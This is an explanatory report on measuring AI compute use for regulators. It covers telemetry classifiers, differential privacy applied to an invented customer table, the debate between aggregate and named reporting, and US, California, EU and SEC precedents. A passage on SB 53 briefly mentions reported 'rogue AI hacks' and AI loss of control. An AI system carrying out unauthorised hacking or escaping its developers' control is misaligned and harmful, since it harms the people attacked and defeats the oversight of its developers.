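# Aggregate and differentially private statistics on large-scale AI compute use

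## What would be counted, and the tools for protecting published figures

Aggregate statistics on AI compute are totals and counts that describe how much computing power goes into training and running AI models, without naming the companies that use it. A government could learn from them, for example, that customers used a billion GPU-hours last quarter, or that three customers used more than 100 million each. Whoever compiles the statistics can withhold some figures, round them or add random noise so that readers cannot work out any one company's use. Alternatively, developers or cloud providers can tell the government who is training what. US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and rescinded in January 2025, took this approach by requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

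### Operations, GPU-hours and runs

Compute means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Its basic unit is the operation, usually a single multiplication or addition of two numbers, which the field abbreviates as FLOP (floating-point operation). Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity in their data centers, bill for hardware and time, so the figure they have ready to hand is the GPU-hour: one AI chip used for one hour. The conversion is a multiplication:

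operations = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations takes tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 chips about 90 days, or on the order of 100 million GPU-hours. Newer chips do more operations per hour, so a national total in GPU-hours understates growth whenever customers replace old hardware. A table that mixes chip generations has to either weight each chip by its peak speed or convert to operations, which relies on a guess at utilization, the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice.

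A large training run is a training job above a stated amount of compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Runs are harder to count than GPU-hours. Heim and colleagues divide a model's life into design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning on a smaller dataset) and deployment, and a developer can spend compute on the same model at every stage. If a company trains a model for two months, stops, and resumes a month later with new data, a statistician could count one run or two. Whoever publishes the counts has to set a rule for such cases first. Counting GPU-hours per customer doesn't require such a rule, which is one reason to prefer it.

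Some of the largest users own all the chips they use, so a survey of rented capacity alone would miss them. Heim and colleagues want any scheme to include these companies, and would not exempt a technology firm's use because the firm labels it internal.

### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers do not normally read their customers' code, data or model settings, but they see a good deal of other information. Heim and colleagues sorted this information by how close it comes to the customer's own work, using providers' privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers. Providers already hold the information furthest from that work, which includes account details, such as names, billing addresses and payment data, and billing records of what hardware the customer requested and for how long. They also monitor whole clusters (groups of linked machines) to keep the service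 healthy, recording power draw and traffic between machines. Some monitor individual machines and log how busy each chip and its memory are.

A provider can use these records to estimate how much compute a customer used, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The billing record is enough for a rough estimate, which multiplies the peak speed of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed utilization. This estimate doesn't show whether the customer used the compute for one big training run, a dozen small ones or serving a finished model to the public, and part of it may have gone unused. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) uses per-second readings from a large academic cluster to examine the intervals in which a running job holds a chip but leaves it inactive. A published total therefore has to specify whether it counts the hours chips were rented or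 the hours they were working. Providers that log chip activity or memory traffic can get closer to the working figure.

A provider can also estimate the type of work, and the evidence on this has improved a lot since 2024. The crudest clue is the size of the order: a customer who asks for tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network is probably going to train a large model. Finer clues come from the machines' activity. Heim and colleagues expected large-scale training to keep chips steadily busy, pass data between machines in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. They cited classifiers that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but were cautious about the figure because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than in a commercial data center, and because a 5% error rate might give a regulator too many false alarms.

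Two years later, classifiers are more accurate and need less information. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that used nine routine readings from each chip, including power, temperature and memory use, and distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes one that used a current probe clamped around the power supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 instead of the chip's own readings. It distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

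*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses the power draw of a whole facility to detect training. Large training jobs alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and this rhythm shows up in the building's power draw. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, the power data was simulated, and the method detects a regular cycle, so another load with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

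These accuracies are probably good enough for a count of large runs. A statistical office can first use billing records to identify the few customers with enough chips for a large run, and then ask about the doubtful cases. But with so few candidates, a single mistake can distort the count. If the true count is three, one misread job puts the reported count off by a third.

Providers cannot tell from such signals which dataset was used to train a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues call these checks detailed workload verification, and found them largely impossible without direct access to the customer's code or data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use the same division between accounting, classification and detailed verification in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They suggest doing detailed verification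 in secure areas inside the hardware, where a customer could prove a fact about a job without exposing the job itself, but a table of totals does not require that technology.

### Trends, evidence and readers

Aggregate statistics can show a regulator levels and trends across the industry, for example that total GPU-hours doubled in a year, or that the number of customers able to train a frontier model rose from three to eight. Heim and colleagues recommend "aggregated and anonymized" usage data for this purpose, and say a government could then address unequal access to compute and market concentration. They also want providers to help with enforcement, for instance by refusing compute to a developer who has not notified the government of a large run. Enforcement requires evidence about a particular firm, so that firm must be identified at some point.

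Submitting figures to a regulator carries different risks from publishing them. Competitors, investors and foreign governments can combine a published table with whatever else they know, and nobody can withdraw it. A submitted table has few readers, and a law can bind them, but they may hold powers over the companies in it. A regulator might therefore receive exact figures and publish blurred ones, or receive only blurred figures itself. Heim and colleagues also describe a milder arrangement, in which providers keep the records and hand them over only when an existing legal authority, such as a warrant, requires it.

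### An invented quarter

The table below gives three months of invented GPU-hour figures for ten customers, A to J, and three cloud providers, P, Q and R. Each customer uses a single provider, though real customers may use several.

| Provider | Customers and their GPU-hours (millions) | Provider total (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| P | A 400, F 30, J 4 | 434 |
| Q | B 250, D 80, H 10, I 6 | 346 |
| R | C 150, E 50, G 20 | 220 |
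| All | ten customers | 1,000 |

The amounts are deliberately uneven. A accounts for 40% of all use, A, B and C together for 80%, and I and J together for 1%. Each provider has one customer above 100 million GPU-hours, roughly the amount needed for a 10^26-operation run on H100 chips.

### Suppression, coarsening and noise

Statisticians call the protection of published tables disclosure avoidance and group its methods into a few families. This section uses the short definitions in the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the order that banned noise from the publications of two US statistical agencies.

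Suppression means withholding a cell (one number in the table). An agency may do this because too few contributors are counted in the cell, or because one or two of them make up nearly all of it. The second test is called a dominance rule. Provider P's total is an obvious candidate for suppression, since 400 million of its 434 million hours belong to A.

Coarsening means publishing less detail, through rounding, grouping or ranges. Rounded to the nearest 50 million, the provider totals become 450 million, 350 million and 200 million. Grouping the ten customers by size gives three above 100 million, five between 10 and 100 million and two below 10 million. Agencies have long coarsened their statistics, but Mather (2026), in *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?*, points out that they have generally combined coarsening with other methods rather than relying on it as the main defense.

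Noise infusion means adding random amounts to either the underlying records or the finished figures. The amounts can be small and informal, or calculated to meet a mathematical guarantee, the best known of which is differential privacy. The privacy researcher who blogs as Ted explains in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that practitioners usually achieve differential privacy by capping what any one contributor can add to a statistic, then adding noise in proportion to the cap.

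### Differential privacy

The definition comes from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, which first appeared in 2006. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra unit, such as one extra customer. Call them neighbors. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbors and every set S of possible results,

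Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

The inequality must also hold with x and x′ exchanged. The agency is therefore almost as likely to publish any given result without the customer's data as with it. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the two probabilities can differ. The limit is a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 20 at ε = 3.

The guarantee holds regardless of what a reader already knows. Even someone who has every other row of the table gains only this limited amount of evidence about the remaining one. However, differential privacy does not prevent inferences about a person that could be drawn without their data. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an observer knows that Alice smokes. A study that links smoking to lung disease will raise the observer's estimate of her risk whether or not she took part.

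Rounding and suppression alone cannot satisfy the definition, because a procedure without randomness satisfies it only if it publishes the same thing for every dataset. In the example table, three customers, including A, exceed 100 million GPU-hours. An agency that rounds counts to the nearest five would publish 5, but without A the count would be two and the agency would publish 0. A reader who knows every other customer's usage would therefore learn for certain that A exceeds 100 million GPU-hours.

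The amount of noise the guarantee requires depends on the statistic's sensitivity, written Δ, which is the most that adding or removing one unit can change the statistic over all possible pairs of neighbors. A count of customers has a sensitivity of 1. A sum of GPU-hours has no fixed sensitivity until someone caps each customer's contribution.

Given Δ, the standard recipe is the Laplace mechanism. The agency computes the true value f(x) and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, whose density is

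p(y) = (1 / 2λ) × e^(−|y|/λ)

The scale is λ = Δ/ε, and the standard deviation of the noise is √2 × λ. This scale gives ε-differential privacy because, for any published value t, the densities under two neighboring datasets x and x′ differ by a factor of at most e^(|f(x) − f(x′)|/λ). The true values f(x) and f(x′) are never more than Δ apart, so the factor is at most e^(Δ/λ), which equals e^ε. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) proves that the mechanism is not ε-differentially private at any smaller scale. It also documents software packages that underestimated Δ and therefore added too little noise.

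Suppose the agency now publishes the number of customers above 100 million GPU-hours, with ε = 1. The true count is 3, Δ is 1, the scale is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published figure will be between 1 and 5 about 86% of the time and below zero about one time in forty. The agency can then replace a negative figure with zero, or round to a whole number, and the guarantee still holds, since Dwork and colleagues show that nothing computed from a protected result can weaken it.

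Suppose a competitor knows all the other rows behind the same figure and thinks there is a 50% chance that A is in the data. With A, the true count is 3, and the noisy count has about a 70% chance of exceeding 2.5. Without A, the true count is 2, and the chance is about 30%. If the competitor learns that the published figure is above 2.5, the probability they assign to A being in the data rises from 50% to about 70%. At ε = 1, no published figure could raise it above about 73%.

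The noise does not depend on the size of the count, so an error of 1.4 that hardly matters in a count of 3,000 hospitals matters a great deal in a count of three AI developers. A smaller ε would protect A better, but at ε = 0.1 the standard deviation rises to 14, more than the number of customers in the table. According to Dwork and colleagues, a useful count needs an ε of at least roughly one divided by the number of entries, or about 0.1 for ten customers. A small industry therefore cannot use the strong settings of differential privacy and still publish useful counts.

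### A run, a customer or a provider

The definition does not specify what the extra unit is. For compute statistics it could be a training run, a customer or a cloud provider, and the same ε gives a different guarantee in each case. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit*, a chapter in a handbook for practitioners, warns that units in real deployments may not correspond to individuals, which makes the guarantee harder to interpret.

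Suppose an agency publishes the number of large training runs and protects each run at ε = 1. Adding or removing one run changes the count by one, so the noise is again about 1.4. If customer A carried out five of those runs, A as a company gets much weaker protection, because the guarantee for five runs together is only ε = 5. Since e^5 is about 148, a published figure could be 148 times as likely with A in the data as without. To protect A itself at ε = 1, the agency has to assume a maximum number of large runs per customer and scale the noise to that maximum.

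If the unit of protection is the provider, removing P also removes its customers A, F and J from the table. Only one of them is above 100 million GPU-hours in the invented quarter, but sensitivity depends on every possible table, and a provider could host several customers that large. If the agency allows for up to five per provider, the noise added to the count has a standard deviation of about 7, while the true count is 3.

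Official statistics already involve choosing which unit to protect. The Census Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* describes demonstration tables on American businesses in which the guarantee covers each establishment "with respect to its existence." An establishment is a single place of business, so a firm with many sites receives less protection than a firm with one. A claim that a table is differentially private at ε = 1 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the protected unit. NIST, the US standards institute, issued final guidelines for evaluating such guarantees in 2025, partly because a lack of standards had made vendors' claims hard to judge.

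Published statistics may need to protect how much compute a customer uses rather than whether it appears in the data. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2026) describes the confidentiality of business data as understudied. It notes that standard differential privacy was developed for data on persons, where the danger is that someone detects a person's presence in the data. Nobody would be surprised to find a leading AI developer among a large cloud provider's customers, but the developer wants to hide the amount it uses. Hiding A's 400 million GPU-hours in a total of 1,000 million takes noise on the scale of 400 million.

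## The case for giving regulators only aggregates

Supporters of giving regulators only aggregates argue that a government can answer most of its questions about AI compute with totals and counts, and that collecting customers' names adds risk for little gain. Nobody appears to have published a complete scheme for noisy compute statistics, so the proposal has to be assembled from parts.

Many of the arguments come from objections to a rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024. The rule would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, as well as the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run and the customer's training practices. The department received 522 comments, according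 to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024).

### What a regulator would ask

Two Georgetown University researchers, Feldgoise and Dohmen, commented that Commerce should explain the AI monitoring more clearly and delay it until allies had adopted matching rules. A government that listed its questions before collecting data would probably include the six below. The accuracy figures are rough judgments of how large an error would have to be to change a policy decision.

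| Question | Accuracy needed | What would do |
|---|---|---|
| How many training runs exceed 10^26 operations? | Within one or two while there are only a few; within about 20% once there are dozens | A count, or a range such as 1–5, 6–20 or over 20 |
| How large is the largest run? | Within a factor of about three | A range |
| How fast is total use growing? | Each total within about 5% | Two totals compiled the same way |
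| How does use divide between training and inference? | Within about 5 percentage points | Two totals, or one percentage |
| Where are the chips? | Within about 10% for planning a region's power supply | Totals for large regions, ranges for small ones |
| What share do foreign customers use? | Enough to tell a small share from a large one | A range such as under 10%, 10–25% or over 25% |

Growth requires the most accurate totals of these. Suppose total compute use doubles. If each total has an independent error of about 5%, their ratio has an error of about 7% (5% × √2). The measured growth will then typically fall between 1.86 and 2.14 times, so the agency won't mistake it for a 50% rise. If each total has an error of 20%, the ratio has an error of about 28%, and the agency could easily mistake the doubling for a 50% rise. An error that repeats every quarter does less harm. For example,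 a survey that always misses a tenth of all use still measures the growth rate correctly, even though it understates the level.

The size of the largest run can be reported much less precisely, because governments tend to set thresholds in powers of ten. If customer A in the invented quarter used all of its 400 million GPU-hours for a single run on H100 chips, the run would take about 4 × 10^26 operations. A regulator could learn that the largest run was between 10^26 and 10^27 operations without learning A's figure. The split between training and inference can also be approximate. If a classifier puts 3% of GPU-hours in the wrong category, the training share is off by at most 3 percentage points.

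Location and foreign share are harder to report safely because one data center may account for most of a region's total, and one customer may account for most of the foreign total. If C were the only foreign customer in the example table, the foreign share would be 15%, which is C's exact share. Reporting a range instead would hide the exact figure.

All six questions concern levels and trends, but in 2024 Commerce wanted to stop particular foreign actors from misusing American cloud services. In its rule, Commerce asked each provider for its number of customers and a description of its foreign customer bases. BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies including Microsoft and Oracle, argued that this information would not help, because cyberattacks are the work of "specific malicious actors" rather than groups of customers.

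### Trade secrets and stored records

Companies treat the details of how they train models as trade secrets. SIIA (2024), a trade association whose members include cloud providers, called this information "extremely sensitive and confidential" and doubted that customers would share it with their provider. The US-China Business Council made a similar point (USCBC 2024). According to SIIA, a provider normally sees only the amount of compute and the type of infrastructure used for a customer's model. Providers could infer more from machine activity, but those two facts are enough to produce a table of GPU-hours.

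Even a bare usage record can be revealing if it names the customer. A competitor who learned that a developer had booked 30,000 chips for 90 days from March could guess roughly when the developer's next model would be ready and how much compute had gone into it. A national total that includes the same booking reveals far less, provided it covers enough other customers.

The proposed rule would also have covered a lot of lawful work. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, pointed out in its comment (CDT, 2024) that the definition included models with "potential capabilities" that "could" assist an attack. Ordinary coding models can already help people find software vulnerabilities, and almost any text generator can produce misinformation. CDT concluded that any foreign customer training a large model might end up in a government file. SIIA expected the volume of irrelevant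 reports to overwhelm the officials looking for real threats.

Stored records can be stolen, too. Commerce wanted providers to keep identifying information on foreign customers for two years after an account closed or was last used. CDT warned that this would make providers attractive targets for the kind of attack the rule was meant to prevent, and BSA asked for a limit of 90 days. Both were talking about the providers' files, but the argument applies equally to a government's copy. An agency that receives only totals has no customer list that could be stolen or later used for another purpose.

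Even if regulators receive only aggregates, providers still hold the customer records. They need billing records to run their businesses, and some statistics would require them to collect more. To calculate an accurate foreign share, a provider has to know which customers are foreign. CDT noted that a driver's license doesn't prove that a customer is American, since foreign visitors can get one, and that the rule would therefore push providers to demand passports or green cards. It was particularly worried about journalists and dissidents, and wanted providers to destroy the documents promptly after checking them. A statistical agency could avoid this extra collection by using billing addresses, but it would miss foreign customers who buy through an American subsidiary.

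SIIA and BSA predicted that intrusive rules would drive customers to foreign providers. If they were right, named reporting would also damage the statistics, because US totals would fall while the same training continued elsewhere. But both are trade associations with an interest in making this prediction, and neither offered evidence of how many customers would leave.

### What US law lets a government demand

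*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines what the US Constitution allows the government to demand from cloud providers. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches but generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a third party. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this principle to the phone numbers a caller dialed, which the phone company recorded for its own business, and distinguished them from the content of the call. Lu reasons that the amount of compute a customer buys is like the dialed numbers and therefore probably unprotected, while encrypted data is like the content of the call.

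How the provider obtains the information also matters. If a law forces a provider to search customers' data in ways it otherwise would not, a court may treat the provider as a government agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search. Lu is mainly concerned with encrypted content and training data, but the reasoning also suggests some caution about requiring providers to report training and inference separately, since a provider that keeps only billing records might have to start classifying its customers' work.

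The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Under the test in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government can make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if this is not unduly burdensome. Lu expects that a requirement to report when a training run took place and how much compute it used would pass this test. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously is more doubtful, because the provider would have to give an opinion. Lu thinks forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional.

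Supporters of aggregates can cite Lu for limiting reports to objective measurements, but not for leaving out names. Lu also defends reporting "transactional data", including names, IP addresses and payment details, because providers already collect it in the ordinary course of business. Lu does not argue for reporting only aggregates or for adding noise, and concedes that compute governance may become less useful as regulators receive less information.

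Aggregates have a clearer legal advantage under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act prohibits companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving the government information about a customer without a subpoena, court order or warrant, except in narrow cases such as consent or an emergency. Salgado and Litt (2024) argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the proposed rule appeared to require what the act forbids, and that neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute. Salgado had directed law enforcement and information security at Google, and Litt had been general counsel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. CDT, SIIA and BSA raised the same objection, and BSA thought the act protected even the estimated number of operations in a foreign customer's training run.

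A total covering many customers probably falls outside the act, which protects information "pertaining to a subscriber or customer." This is less clear for Provider P's total in the example table, because A accounts for 92% of it and A's lawyers could argue that P would be disclosing information about A. If Congress amended the act to allow named reports, aggregates would lose this advantage.

### Modest duties and California's incident reports

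Supporters also argue that legislators will pass a modest duty more readily than an ambitious one, and they usually cite California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed testing and other requirements on developers of models above a compute threshold. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law focused mainly on transparency. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

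SB 53 requires aggregate reporting, though on safety incidents rather than compute. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The office must send it to the legislature and the governor, but the provision does not expressly require publication. The first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

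SB 53's anonymized yearly report is a much better model for what a government releases than for what it receives. Developers must report each critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state therefore knows which company had the incident. SB 53 exempts the individual reports from California's public records law, and readers of the anonymized yearly report will not learn which models pose a threat, as CalMatters (2025) observed.

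SB 53 also shows how much an aggregate depends on its definitions. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury or meets another of the law's tests. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a hacking incident involving OpenAI fell outside the law. An accurate yearly total could therefore leave out an event that most readers would expect it to include. A count of training runs could likewise miss a large run if developers can split it into parts that each stay below the threshold.

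A modest duty may also expand over time. In November 2026, less than 14 months after signing SB 53, Newsom released recommendations for mandatory state standards, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies may resist modest duties too. BSA wanted Commerce to drop even the request for the number of customers, saying that broad collection of business information would undermine trust in US providers. It suggested that foreign customers report their compute use to the government themselves once they passed a threshold such as 10^26 operations, and that providers check only that the customer had filed. The government would collect very little information this way, but it would still know who had submitted each report.

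### Usage statistics from AI companies

Google's system for studying how people use its AI features is closer to what supporters of aggregates want, because the recipient never sees individual records. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones. If users agree to help improve the app, their phones encrypt some transcripts and upload them to a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a server designed so that even the server's operator cannot see inside. There, a language model sorts each transcript into a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The software then counts the transcripts in each topic and adds noise to the counts, which gives each user differential privacy at ε = 1 in the published example. Google receives only the noisy counts.

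Outsiders can inspect the code and check that the sealed environment runs only that code, although Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses. A version for compute use could process providers' billing records instead of transcripts and send the regulator only totals. It would still need a separate check that the records were genuine, because if a provider entered false GPU-hours, the total would be wrong even if the code ran correctly.

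Compute use is also spread less evenly across customers than Recorder use is across users. Google can limit each user's influence on the topic counts and still learn what Recorder's users do as a group. But limiting the influence of a customer as large as A would remove much of what the regulator wants to measure.

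## The case for named reports

Supporters of named reports argue that too few companies train AI models at the largest scale for totals to be of much use. Regulators usually ask about a specific company: what it is training, how well it protects the model from theft, and what its safety tests found.

Suppose that in the quarter after the invented one, customer C cuts its use from 150 million GPU-hours to 50 million, while F raises its own from 30 million to 130 million. The national total is still 1,000 million, with three customers above 100 million, five between 10 and 100 million, and two below 10 million. A regulator who receives only these figures would see no change, although F now uses enough compute for a 10^26-operation run. Totals for each provider would show P's rising from 434 to 534 million, but the regulator couldn't tell whether A or F was responsible.

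Totals are also hard to check. If provider Q leaves out customer D, it reports 266 million GPU-hours instead of 346 million, and nothing about the lower figure looks wrong. A regulator with names could ask D how much compute it bought and from whom. Names also help when the same hours are counted twice. If Q rents chips from P and resells them to D, both providers may report D's 80 million hours, making the national total 80 million too high. Without names, a customer that buys 60 million hours from each of two providers also looks like two medium-sized customers instead of one large one.

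This argument applies more to unchecked totals than to totals in general. An agency could leave the names with the providers and send auditors to inspect their billing records, which would probably catch Q's omission. The customer that splits its purchases is harder to catch, because someone has to compare both providers' records.

A bigger problem with aggregates is that they are hard to follow up. If total use doubles in a quarter, a regulator will want to know who is behind the increase and what they are training. Without names, it would have to ask every provider, and the answers would amount to named reports.

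### The know-your-customer proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed rules for cloud providers modeled on those for banks. US banks must verify their customers' identities, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Cloud providers would apply similar rules to customers whose compute use reached roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had needed at the time. A provider would record the customer's directors and main owners, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and watch for changes in use.

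Providers would keep most records on large customers themselves and report to the government only those customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs include being on the Entity List (a US trade blacklist), unclear sources of funding, and a request for far more compute than leading models typically need. A national total contains none of this information. Once a provider knew who its customers were, the government could also order it to suspend a particular customer's access, which is not possible with chips that a company has already bought and taken away.

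Banking also shows some of what can go wrong. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Some customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise divide a large project among several accounts or providers. Compliance also cost financial firms in the US an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a compute scheme to cost much less because it would cover so few customers. They also expected few borderline cases, since most customers would use either far less than the threshold or far more.

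A provider can know a customer's name without knowing what the customer is doing. Egan and Heim acknowledged that providers would struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose, and that some sell "confidential computing" services designed to keep the provider from seeing a customer's data. They also accepted that their scheme would miss smaller models, including some that already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

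In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) also recommended collecting aggregate totals for customers below the threshold. Every six months, providers would tell Commerce how much compute they had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small-scale use from China, for example, might mean that developers were splitting up large runs, but Commerce would need information about individual customers to confirm it.

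### US reporting rules from 2023 to 2026

Executive Order 14110 led to the January 2024 proposal on cloud providers' foreign customers. It also directed Commerce to collect named reports from AI developers and from owners of very large computing clusters, who would have to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power.

The cloud proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), also drew on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, which required Commerce to make providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the rule would also have applied to foreign companies that resell American cloud services. Even some critics of the AI monitoring supported customer identification, which Feldgoise and Dohmen called "an important step" despite its limitations.

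The rule for developers and cluster owners followed in September 2024. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have had to notify Commerce if it was doing either of the following or planned to within six months:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second for AI training and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

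A cluster of that speed would contain roughly 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilization, it could complete a 10^26-operation run in about a month. Commerce also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Without such a rule, two companies could report figures that differed by a factor of two for the same run.

Companies would have to file notices every quarter. Commerce would then send each company questions, which it would have 30 days to answer, with seven days to respond to any requests for clarification. The questions would have to cover the company's current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous capabilities and flaws. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would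 have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

Commerce gave several reasons for wanting this information, and aggregates would have served only some of them. It wanted to know how many US companies were developing such models, and a count would have been enough for that. But it also wanted to know which models were secure enough for military products and whether particular models could help someone build a biological weapon. An average of the companies' test results would not show which models were secure or dangerous, and a single dangerous model is enough to cause concern.

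The reporting burden would have been modest. Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. It would have treated the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which allows disclosure only if the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defense.

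Neither proposal had become a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the order's instructions to collect AI reports, but the separate 2021 order on identifying foreign customers remained in place.

Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would put new duties on AI developers. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would also override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It would also override state laws. As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House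 floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

In the meantime, state law is the main source of reporting duties for US developers. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Besides the incident reports described earlier, the largest of these companies must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Coverage depends on training compute, but the law does not require companies to report how much compute they use. It also does not require cloud providers to identify their customers, although the vetoed SB 1047 would have required this of companies that operate large computing clusters.

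The European Union's AI Act requires a named report triggered by compute. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Some American companies must therefore tell the Commission about large training runs that they need not report to the US federal government.

### Collecting by name and publishing in aggregate

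A regulator could also collect named reports and publish only totals. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does this for private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds. Investment advisers registered with the SEC must file a confidential report, Form PF, if they manage at least $150 million in private fund assets. Most file once a year, while certain larger advisers file more often and in more detail. Congress required the reports after the 2008 financial crisis, and the SEC began collecting them in 2012. Until then, regulators relied partly on unrepresentative commercial databases to which funds contributed voluntarily.

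The SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026) explains how the filings become public statistics. Staff look for missing reports and unusual figures, and contact the advisers concerned. In 2018 the SEC announced settlements with 13 advisers who had repeatedly failed to file. Staff add up the corrected figures, round them, and replace numbers that might expose an adviser's business with asterisks. The results appear every quarter in *Private Funds Statistics*, which has more than 140 tables and is usually at least six months behind. For the second quarter of 2025, it covered 54,206 funds.

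Far fewer people read the named filings. The conditions in the table below come from the SEC report and the statute that authorizes the form, the U.S. Code's *Reports by investment advisers* section.

| Who | What they can see | Use |
|---|---|---|
| SEC staff | Named filings, if they need them for their work | Policy, research, inspections and investigations |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators | Named filings, which it must keep confidential | Assessing risks to the financial system |
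| Other federal agencies and self-regulatory bodies | Named filings on request, which they must keep confidential | Purposes within their own jurisdiction |
| Congress | Named filings, under a confidentiality agreement | Not specified |
| Courts | Filings that a court orders the SEC to hand over | Cases brought by the United States or the SEC |
| The public | Totals, rounded and partly masked | Any |

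The statute also exempts the filings from freedom-of-information requests and lets the SEC inspect an adviser's records at any time. The SEC can therefore check a figure against the underlying records, which a recipient of anonymous totals cannot do.

The SEC routinely uses Form PF for enforcement. Its staff search the filings for hedge funds whose reported returns or investments do not fit their stated strategy, and they report that these searches have sometimes led to inspections and investigations. Publishing only totals therefore keeps an adviser's data from its competitors but does not protect the adviser from the regulator. A similar arrangement for compute would not help companies that mainly fear the regulator, unless a separate law kept the filings from enforcement staff.

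The published tables are useful to regulators too. The Financial Stability Oversight Council used an SEC analysis of the confidential filings in its 2024 annual report, and a year later the council updated that analysis from the public tables. So named data may matter most when a regulator is first working out what to measure, and totals may often be enough to follow the trend afterward.

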